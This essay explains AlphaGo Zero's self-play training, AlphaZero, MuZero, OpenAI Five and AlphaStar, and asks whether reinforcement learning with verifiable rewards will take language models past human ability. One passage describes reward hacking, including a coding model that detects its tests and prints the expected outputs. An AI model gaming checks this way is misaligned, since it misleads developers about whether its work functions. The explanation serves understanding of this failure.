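# From AlphaGo's self-play to language models that learn from experience

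## What the analogy claims and the concepts it needs

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program for the board game Go, announced in October 2017 by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Unlike DeepMind's earlier Go programs, which first learned from games between people, it started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and became stronger than any human player. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) the same way.

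By contrast, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, owe most of their abilities to text that people wrote. Since about 2024, developers have also trained them by having the model attempt problems, checking its answers with a program, and making the model more likely to repeat whatever worked. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training closely enough that many researchers expect language models to surpass human ability, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Some forecasts that AI will soon transform the economy depend heavily on that expectation. Judging whether the expectation is justified requires some terms from machine learning.

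### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. In each state, an agent (the system being trained) takes an action, and it receives a numerical reward either immediately or later. Training then makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. Nobody shows the agent the right action, whereas in supervised learning each example comes with the correct answer and the system learns to reproduce it. For a Go program, the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

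That reward arrives once, at the end of a game that may last more than two hundred moves, and a lost game can contain many excellent ones. Working out which moves deserve credit is a large part of the difficulty of RL. The two main learned components are the policy and the value function. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. In Go, the value function estimates who will win. With rewards of +1 and −1, the player to move wins 80% of the time from a position with a value of 0.6. If a single move and the opponent's reply take a player from a position with a value of 0.1 to one with a value of 0.6, the move was probably good, even if the player blundered later and lost. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero,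 explains that the original AlphaGo used separate neural networks for policy and value, while AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both.

An agent also has to explore by trying actions that its current policy rates poorly, or it would never find out that some of them are better. Exploration fails completely if no attempt succeeds, because every attempt then earns the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from. A beginner at Go who only played champions would be in roughly that position.

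Self-play avoids this by having the agent play both sides. The opponent is then always about as good as the learner, from the first random moves until both play better than any person, and the supply of games depends only on computing power. Language model researchers also use the term more loosely, for a system that trains on problems it sets itself, with no opponent in the ordinary sense.

Game programmers measure progress in Elo points, a scale Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games, and one rated 400 points higher wins about ten games for every loss. The scale has no upper limit, so it can measure improvement long after a program has passed the best human. An exam marked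 out of 100 can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, and a human examiner can't measure it once they no longer follow the answers.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, treats each token as an action that adds that token to the text. A finished answer is therefore something like a finished game of hundreds or thousands of moves, although in the simplest case nothing responds to them.

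Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer takes an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the model to predict each token from the ones before it. This is a form of imitation, and the resulting base model continues documents but does not yet answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, some legislation and a note on the calendar for 2009.

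Fine-tuning on human examples comes next. The method is still next-token prediction, but the developer now shows the model only questions paired with good answers, so it learns to respond with answers. Up to this point the model has learned entirely by copying.

RL from human feedback (RLHF) is the first stage that uses rewards. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning corrects the model token by token, whereas RLHF scores a whole response and can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that RLHF mostly changes style and tone, with a smaller gain in ability.

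The stage that matters most for the comparison with AlphaGo Zero is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name along with an openly published training recipe. They kept the machinery of RLHF and replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the model's final answer with the known one. For an instruction with a checkable condition, such as a required length, it checks the condition. Other developers use test suites to verify computer code. Training raises the average of

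*v*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where *x* is the problem and *y* the model's response. The verifier's reward *v* is a fixed positive number if the response is correct and zero if it is not. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the current policy π have moved from those of the model at the start of the stage, π₀, and β sets the price of moving.

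AlphaGo Zero had no such leash, because it started from random play and had nothing worth staying close to. A language model starts RLVR with almost all of its knowledge already in place, and careless training can damage that knowledge. The reward also carries little information, often a single yes or no for a response of several thousand tokens. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes such feedback as weak but easy to scale, and lists among those problems when yes-or-no rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision.

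RLVR went from novelty to standard practice in about a year. In a review of 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called it the new major stage of training and attributed most of that year's progress in capability to it (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the laboratories kept their models about the same size and ran RL for much longer, using computing power they had meant for pretraining.

All these methods share a weakness, which is that they train a model to maximise the reward the developer wrote down, and that may differ from what the developer wanted. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can write a program that recognises those tests and prints the expected outputs. Go leaves little room for this because winning under the rules is the whole purpose of playing. A reward model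 is much more exposed because it only predicts what raters would like, and a language model optimised hard enough against it will produce text that scores well but reads badly. Verifiers reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, and Lambert and colleagues also encountered over-optimisation with theirs on the instructions with checkable conditions.

### The analogy

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy to predict the moves of human players, then improved it through self-play. The resulting program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and became stronger still. Proponents of the analogy argue that language models have now reached the same turning point. In their view, human text and human ratings have brought the models roughly to the level of the people they learned from, and reinforcement learning with rewards that do not depend on human opinion will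 take them beyond it.

This rests on the idea of a human-data ceiling, a limit on any system that learns only from human examples or human ratings. Silver and colleagues wrote cautiously in 2017 that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to reproduce it, while systems that learn from their own experience can in principle exceed human ability. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), made the stronger claim that the method was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who had no part in the work, said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* that when a system learns to imitate humans, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans."

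Singh's version is too strong for language models, at least if "humans" means any particular human. A model that has learned the literature of medicine, law and chemistry contains more knowledge than any one person who wrote it. The ceiling is more plausible for discoveries that nobody has written down, and for ratings, because a rater who mistakes a good idea for a bad one won't reward it.

The parallel also needs correcting, because a language model in RLVR resembles the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero. It first copies people and then learns by trial and error. This need not weaken the argument. The original AlphaGo also started from human data and still beat Lee Sedol, so a program that starts this way can end up above human level. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both had a reward that stayed correct however well they played, because the rules of Go determine who won a game between superhuman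 players just as they do for beginners.

Many advocates therefore emphasize reward. *High-Dimensional Statistics* links the turn towards RLVR to the worry that developers have already used most of the good text for pretraining. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) goes further and argues that the real shortage was always of trustworthy ways to tell good material from bad, not of text, since a model can generate as much text as anyone wants. On that account, AlphaGo Zero succeeded because Go has a perfect verifier built in, and the prospects for language models depend on where else such a verifier can be found.

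The idea has backing in industry and government. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has invested in the company. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), wrote that AlphaGo's breakthrough still informs DeepMind's work towards artificial general intelligence.

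### Three claims that people run together

"RL will do for language models what it did for Go" can mean at least three things, and they need quite different evidence.

Hardly anyone now disputes that RL improves language models. But that doesn't tell us how far it can improve them, because RL might only bring out abilities the models already gained in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defends a version of this view, called the elicitation theory, and compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. A good team can make the car much faster over a season by improving everything around the chassis, but the chassis determines most of what is possible. If the theory is right, the gains from RL could be large and still run out.

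**RL can take language models past the best humans in some domains.** One clear case is enough to establish this claim. Surpassing the best humans requires a reward that stays reliable even for answers no person could have produced, such as one from a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. The model must also reach such answers through exploration, because a verifier can check a proof but doesn't help the model write one.

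**RL will do so across most valuable work.** This claim is about breadth, so success in mathematics alone would not establish it. It could come true in two ways. Developers might find usable rewards for most kinds of work, including management, teaching, litigation and the choice of which scientific question to pursue. Or skills that a model acquires where verifiers exist might transfer to work without them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLVR as the standard method in domains where a program can check the answer against the truth, and gives mathematics and code as examples. Much paid work has no answer that can be checked this way. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reply that the world is full of measurable consequences that could serve as rewards, from sales figures to exam results, and they expect abilities beyond those of any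 human "in many domains". That is a much narrower claim than one about most valuable work, and readers of the essay can easily confuse the two.

Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, depend heavily on the claim about breadth. On that view, a known method already works and mainly needs more computing power and more training tasks, so transformative AI could be a few years away. Someone who accepts only that RL can beat the best humans in some domains should expect AI to become extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming, and work that nobody can score automatically to change much more slowly.

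An intermediate position is that RL might produce superhuman AI researchers first, because AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. Those AI researchers might then find better ways to train models for everything else, so timelines could be short even if RL itself never trains models to do most jobs. This assumes that a verifier can score the parts of research that matter, including the judgement about which experiments are worth running, and that better training methods exist.

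How fast a system can learn from experience is a separate question from whether it can. A Go program gets the result as soon as a game ends, and it can play millions of games. Silver and Sutton call the transition to learning from experience "imminent", but they also point out that a new drug still needs trials, which take time, and that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement.

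## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero surpassed human play

A Go program has to look ahead, but it can't examine every continuation. The first player can choose among 361 points, and a game may last 300 moves. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, estimates in Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang* that the full tree of possibilities is roughly 361³⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position without looking ahead, with a search that tries a small number of continuations. The network guides the search, whose results become the network's training examples.

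### Choosing a move

Given a position *s*, the network computes

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here *p* is the policy, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value *v* is between −1 and 1, from the point of view of the player to move. The network's input is the stones on the board, the seven previous positions (because the rules forbid some repetitions) and the colour to play. Before training, the network's parameters, θ, are random, so *p* and *v* are useless.

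The search, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search, runs a series of simulations from the current position. Each simulation walks down a tree of possible moves, and at every position it picks the move *a* with the highest total of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), where *U*(*s*, *a*) = *k* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(total visits) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is an exploration bonus that grows with *P*, the probability the network gave the move beforehand (its prior), and shrinks with *N*, the number of simulations that have already tried it. The total counts visits to all the moves at that position, and *k* is a constant that controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses that value to update the averages of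 all the moves on the path. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the game's actual result instead. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

In an invented example with *k* = 1, the network gives an obvious move a prior of 50% and an odd-looking one 10%, and spreads the rest over the other moves. The first 16 simulations all go through the obvious move and return an average value of 0.27. That move's bonus is then 0.5 × 4 / 17, or about 0.12, for a total of 0.39. The odd move has no visits and its *Q* starts at zero, but its bonus is 0.1 × 4 / 1 = 0.40, so the next simulation tries it. If its average settles at 0.32 over many visits, then after 1,600 simulations it has 1,120 visits, the obvious move has about 370, and the others have about 110 combined. By then the odd move's bonus is less than 0.004, and it stays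 ahead because of its higher average value.

AlphaGo Zero turns these visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, each move's probability is its share of the visits, so the odd move gets 1,120 / 1,600 = 70%. The program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, so that the training games vary. After that, it plays the most-visited move. DeepMind also mixed random noise into the priors at the current position, so that the search would occasionally try a move to which the network had given a very low probability.

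### Learning from the game

The program plays both sides in this way until the game is over and the rules determine the winner. Every position then becomes a training example with three parts: the position *s*, the search probabilities π, and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

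The first term trains the value function. When the network estimates 0.3, the error is 0.7² = 0.49 if the player wins and 1.3² = 1.69 if the player loses. A single result is poor evidence of a position's value, but over thousands of similar positions, the estimate that minimises the error is the average result.

The second term trains the policy, and is smallest when *p* equals π. In the example, the target for the odd move is 70% and the network's prior was 10%. That move adds −0.7 × log 0.1, or about 1.61, to the loss, and would add only 0.25 if the network raised its probability to 70%. A single update raises the probability by much less than that, because the same parameters are used for every other position too. The last term is a small penalty on large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

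The improved network then guides the search in the next batch of games. Silver and colleagues drew their training positions from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, they tested the updated network in a 400-game match against the best one so far. They switched to the updated network for generating new games only if it won more than 55% of the match games.

### Why search is a policy improvement step

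This method depends on the search's move probabilities, π, being better than the network's own, *p*. If they are, the search is a policy improvement step, because it produces better choices than the current policy and the network learns to copy them. The improved network then makes the next search better too.

The search has several advantages over the network alone. It judges a move by the positions that follow from it, including the opponent's strongest replies, and it is often easier to see that a group of stones is dead after the fight than before. It also averages many evaluations, so some of the network's errors cancel out. Near the end of a game, it reaches finished positions, which the rules score exactly, and this allows learning to start while the network is still random. Once the network has learned to value late positions correctly, a search from slightly earlier ones can rely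 on those values, and knowledge can spread backwards towards the opening.

Silver and colleagues write that the search probabilities "usually" select much stronger moves than the network alone, but a search that relies on a mistaken value function can prefer a bad move. The game's result, *z*, keeps such mistakes from reinforcing themselves because it is determined by the rules. A network trained only to agree with its own search could learn to do so and still play badly.

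Search also makes it easier to decide which moves deserve credit for a win, because it gives AlphaGo Zero a separate target for every move, including the good moves in games it lost. Dwarkesh Patel is right that this avoids much of the difficulty, though he overstates it slightly when he calls the search's suggestion "strictly better" at every move in his introduction to the interview with Jang.

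### The results in Go

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. At 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, those games would take about twelve years to play one after another, so it must have played many at once. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are long forced chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

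AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. At 72 hours, DeepMind played it against AlphaGo Lee under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It used four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Part of that margin came from two improvements to the network's design that AlphaGo Lee lacked, rather than from self-play. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately by training four versions of the network on the same set of games. Switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

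DeepMind then trained a larger network from scratch for 40 days and 29 million games, and ran a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

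The bottom row is for a player that used no search and always chose the move with the highest probability in *p*. It is nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors, so the network had learned much of what search found during training. But it is 2,130 points weaker than the same network with search, and almost 700 points weaker than AlphaGo Lee. By these ratings, AlphaGo Zero needed search to become superhuman, both to produce its training targets and to choose its moves during play.

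### What the human games contributed

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. They used the same loss but replaced the search probabilities with the human player's move as the target. On a separate set of professional games, this network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the network from the three-day self-play run. Yet the self-play network, using the same search, became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero had learned to play differently from humans.

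The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicts the winners of professional games. According to its text, the network trained on human games does, but in its table of final errors the self-play network has the lower mean squared error, 0.177 against 0.207.

In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), Satinder Singh said the results suggest that systems based on reinforcement learning can perform "much better" than those that rely on human expertise. The control experiment supports this if relying on human expertise means only imitating it. The KGS network was never trained further on its own games, and the human games it learned to imitate were mostly played by amateurs.

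AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether learning from human games first does lasting harm, because it began with human games and then used the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. It lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. But Master also kept hand-designed inputs and the older method of evaluating positions by playing fast games to the end, so the human games may have had nothing to do with its defeat. Master was already far stronger than any professional. DeepMind therefore showed that Go programs don't need human games, but not that human games hold them back.

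### Chess, shogi and a learned model

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, asked how much of this was specific to Go. Go suits neural networks of this kind because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points, and because a position can be rotated or reflected without changing who is winning. AlphaGo Zero used that symmetry to turn each position into eight training examples. In chess, by contrast, pawns move only forward, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games are drawn.

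AlphaZero stopped exploiting the board's symmetry, predicted the expected result with a draw counting as zero, and used almost identical settings for every game. It also updated one network continuously, without the 400-game matches. Training used 5,000 TPUs to generate 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 24 million games of shogi in twelve. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours and Elmo, the champion shogi program, in under two.

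Stockfish and Elmo were already superhuman after decades of work on hand-written evaluation rules and very fast search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports the fuller 2018 evaluation, in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In chess, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Counting draws as half, it scored 57%, a lead of only about 50 Elo points, although frequent draws shrink Elo differences. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. In Go, it won 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

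In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time because it was better at selecting which positions to examine.

AlphaZero's method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), acknowledges that highly skilled AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly.

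AlphaZero also had to know the rules in advance. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that its search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. Their program, MuZero, uses a learned model for all three instead. One part of the network turns the board into an internal state, which is a set of numbers. Another takes that state and a possible move and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. A third computes a policy and a value from each state, and the tree search then proceeds much as in AlphaZero. The internal state only has to support accurate predictions of policy, value and reward, so it need not resemble a board.

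MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules. It also set a new record for average score across 57 Atari video games, again without the rules. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

MuZero learned a model of each game but still had to practise on the game itself. The game supplied the legal moves at each turn, the consequences of the moves MuZero played and the final result. For Atari, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. That much practice is feasible only when the real environment is a fast program.

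### The conditions Go met

In 2017, Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero, which a developer would have to replace for another game: the rules, an exact scoring method, the grid shape of the board and its symmetries. They said their approach applies most directly to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. AlphaZero soon worked without the symmetries. The list covers only what the programmers supplied. A fuller checklist, which also includes several things the game itself made easy, has six conditions.

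1. The rules are exact. For any position, a program can list every legal move and compute precisely what each one leads to. No cards or pieces are hidden, unlike in poker, which MuZero's developers say their method does not directly address, or in the video games that DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five later played.

2. The simulator is fast, and mistakes in it cost nothing. The search can try a terrible move, see it fail and go back, 1,600 times in less than half a second. The amount of computation needed has since fallen a long way. Jang reports that KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, cut the cost of training a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40.

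3. The winner is unambiguous, at any level of play. Even in Go this took some care. Human players stop when they agree that the outcome is clear, often dozens of moves before the board is settled, and then agree on which stones are dead. A program can't train on an agreement of that kind, so AlphaGo Zero used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that counts stones and surrounded points mechanically. It sometimes credits a player with stones that any human would call lost, and programs have to play on until they have actually captured them.

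4. The opponent is always of equal strength, because the program plays both sides. That does not guarantee that the opponent will find every weakness, as Wang and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) later demonstrated.

5. All other positions follow from one starting position. DeepMind did not have to collect or write any problems for AlphaGo Zero. It began every game with an empty board, and the program's own moves, with some randomness in the early ones, produced new positions to learn from. As play improved, so did the positions.

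6. Even random play produces a signal. AlphaGo Zero's training games ended after at most 722 moves, and the scoring always named a winner, so two players moving at random still produced one +1 and one −1. A beginner trying to prove a hard theorem by random steps would score zero every time. Chess is less generous than Go because it allows draws, and AlphaZero's developers scored overlong training games as draws too, but enough games had a winner for learning to begin.

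## How game-trained agents fared outside board games, 2017 to 2022

Few problems outside board games meet all six conditions, but in 2017 nobody knew how many of them a system needed. Over the next five years, DeepMind and OpenAI tried reinforcement learning on video games, a robot hand and mathematics. They had some remarkable successes but did not produce the general-purpose learner that many people had hoped for.

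### What people expected

In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis hoped that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's would help with protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence), energy consumption and the search for new materials. According to Fortune (2020), Hassabis had already told Silver, on a walk after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, that DeepMind could now "definitely" solve protein folding. In Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), he called AlphaGo a big step towards general-purpose learning algorithms. Quartz's *DeepMind wants to find the next miracle material* pointed out that the method needs a realistic simulator and a number to optimise, such as a material's conductivity. The simulator is usually harder to provide than the number.

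OpenAI also pursued self-play. In August 2017, its program for a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 beat several top professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave an early statement of the human-data ceiling, arguing that supervised systems can only be as good as their training data, whereas self-play data improves as the agent does. That October, OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* described simulated robots that learned to tackle, duck and feint by wrestling each other. A robot trained only to wrestle also stayed upright in simulated wind it had never encountered, while robots trained to walk fell over. The company predicted that self-play would be a core part of powerful AI. In a talk that year, recounted in *An observation on self-play*, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever speculated that competition between agents might produce general intelligence, as rivalry within groups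 may have done in early humans.

AlphaGo Zero also reopened an argument about how suddenly powerful AI might arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long argued that a single AI system could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, which he called "foom". The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side. He argued that one laboratory had discarded human knowledge about Go, simplified its design and got a stronger player, and that computer Go had gone from well below professional level to far above it in about two years. He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression. He expected an AI that could do most of the work in the economy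 to need many tools in complicated combinations, so he considered one more tool to be weak evidence about how fast such an AI would arrive.

Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, raised more practical objections in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He calculated that one of the best Atari programs needed about 83 hours of play to match human scores on the median game, when most people pick up such games in minutes. RL was also unreliable. He trained a program ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers, and three of the runs failed. Researchers at Salesforce had used RL to raise a summarising model's score on a standard automatic measure, but the model with the highest score wrote summaries that broke down into fragments. Irpan could find only two uses of RL outside research, both at Google, one of which reduced the power consumption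 of data centres.

Irpan still thought RL could work. One future he found plausible was using it only to fine-tune a reasonable starting policy produced by supervised learning, as in the original AlphaGo.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate, pointing out that its programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. He thought the same machinery might suffice for other two-player games with no chance or hidden information, but would be less effective on problems less like them. He also expected a system that handled both board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero undermined that prediction in 2019 by learning both with one method, without being given the rules, but his doubt about problems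 less like board games still needed a harder test.

### Dota 2

In the full game of Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units and buildings. In a game of about 45 minutes, OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions, each from thousands of possible actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains how OpenAI trained it.

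OpenAI Five uses five copies of one neural network, one for each hero, to choose actions directly, without tree search. OpenAI trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value function had predicted, and limits how much the policy can change at once. The program played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest.

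Berner and colleagues found that a reward for winning was not enough, so they added smaller rewards for things like collecting resources, based on their own knowledge of the game. They also discounted later rewards. The program acts once every 0.133 seconds, and each step into the future multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1. The time over which rewards still count for much is roughly

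*H* = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9993, the time horizon *H* is about three minutes. A trained agent won more often when the team raised *H* to between six and twelve minutes. Irpan had noted that RL is easier when consequences follow quickly, but with enough practice OpenAI Five could also learn from rewards that arrived minutes later.

OpenAI Five trained over ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). OpenAI (2019) estimated that the system had played for 45,000 years of game time. A version with 10,000 years of play lost to professionals at the 2018 world championship. The final version beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019.

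OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, partly because the 2017 bot had shown odd weaknesses. Players had beaten that bot by leading a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. OpenAI Five was much harder to trick and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that were counted as wins because the humans abandoned them. Without those games, it still won 99%.

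These victories came in a reduced version of the game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, a script bought its equipment, and OpenAI removed some items that let a player control several units. The company had tried to expand the selection to 25 heroes. After several weeks of training, the program played the new ones better than about 95% of people, but despite thousands of years of experience in the game, it was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match. OpenAI thought more training or a larger network might fix this.

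Berner and colleagues conjectured that their method could solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams if developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of the game in parallel. Very little paid work fits that description, and OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to gather outside a game or simulation.

### StarCraft II

DeepMind developed AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds an economy and commands an army in real time. The program has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it receives the result. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

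Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, illustrate the difficulty of finding new strategies through the example of a program that has learned to fight on the ground. To discover the value of aircraft, it would have to build them and learn to fly them well, which takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps. Until then, every attempt would make it play worse, so reinforcement learning would discourage the attempts.

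AlphaStar first learned to predict the actions in recorded human games, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. RL then started from that policy and penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from the policy's. The penalty serves the same purpose as the KL term in RLVR. In some games the agent also earned a reward for following a strategy sampled from human play, so that it would not forget strategies before mastering them.

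Ordinary self-play caused a different problem in StarCraft, where strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays only itself can go round the circle without improving. DeepMind replaced the single opponent with a league. Its main agents were trained to beat every other agent, and most often played the ones they struggled against. "Main exploiters" played only the current main agents, to expose their weaknesses, while "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters didn't have to become good all-round players. DeepMind trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI chips, and kept almost 900 past and present versions as opponents.

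AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official server, with a cap on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's factions, and ranked above 99.8% of players. RL raised its average rating to about 6,050, from the 3,699 it had reached by imitating people.

This was still a lower standard than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaStar played at the level of the best humans but had not clearly surpassed them, and the professional Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues note that its opponents did not know whom they were playing, so the matches did not measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar with practice.

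### Attempts at robots and general agents

In October 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand was trained with RL to turn them without dropping the cube. The training took place entirely in simulation and lasted about 13,000 simulated years. Because no simulator matches a real hand exactly, the developers varied properties such as friction and the cube's size, and the range of variation widened automatically as the policy improved. The physical hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, and in 20% when it needed the maximum of 26.

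The hand is the best evidence from this period that skills learned through RL in a simulator could transfer to the physical world. Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised and could train agents to cope with unfamiliar settings. The hand's success rates suggest a more modest conclusion, since it was unreliable at a single task even after such varied training. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Discussing the decision in 2021, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that a shortage of data had held robotics back and that OpenAI could progress faster in fields with plenty of it.

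In the same year, Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published *Reward is enough*, which argued that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger, for instance, has to see, climb, remember where it buried nuts and take other squirrels into account. If they are right, developers don't need to design each ability separately. But they gave no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need, and the amount could be months or millions of years. The claim is also hard to test, because when an agent's abilities are narrow, a defender can always say that its environment was too simple.

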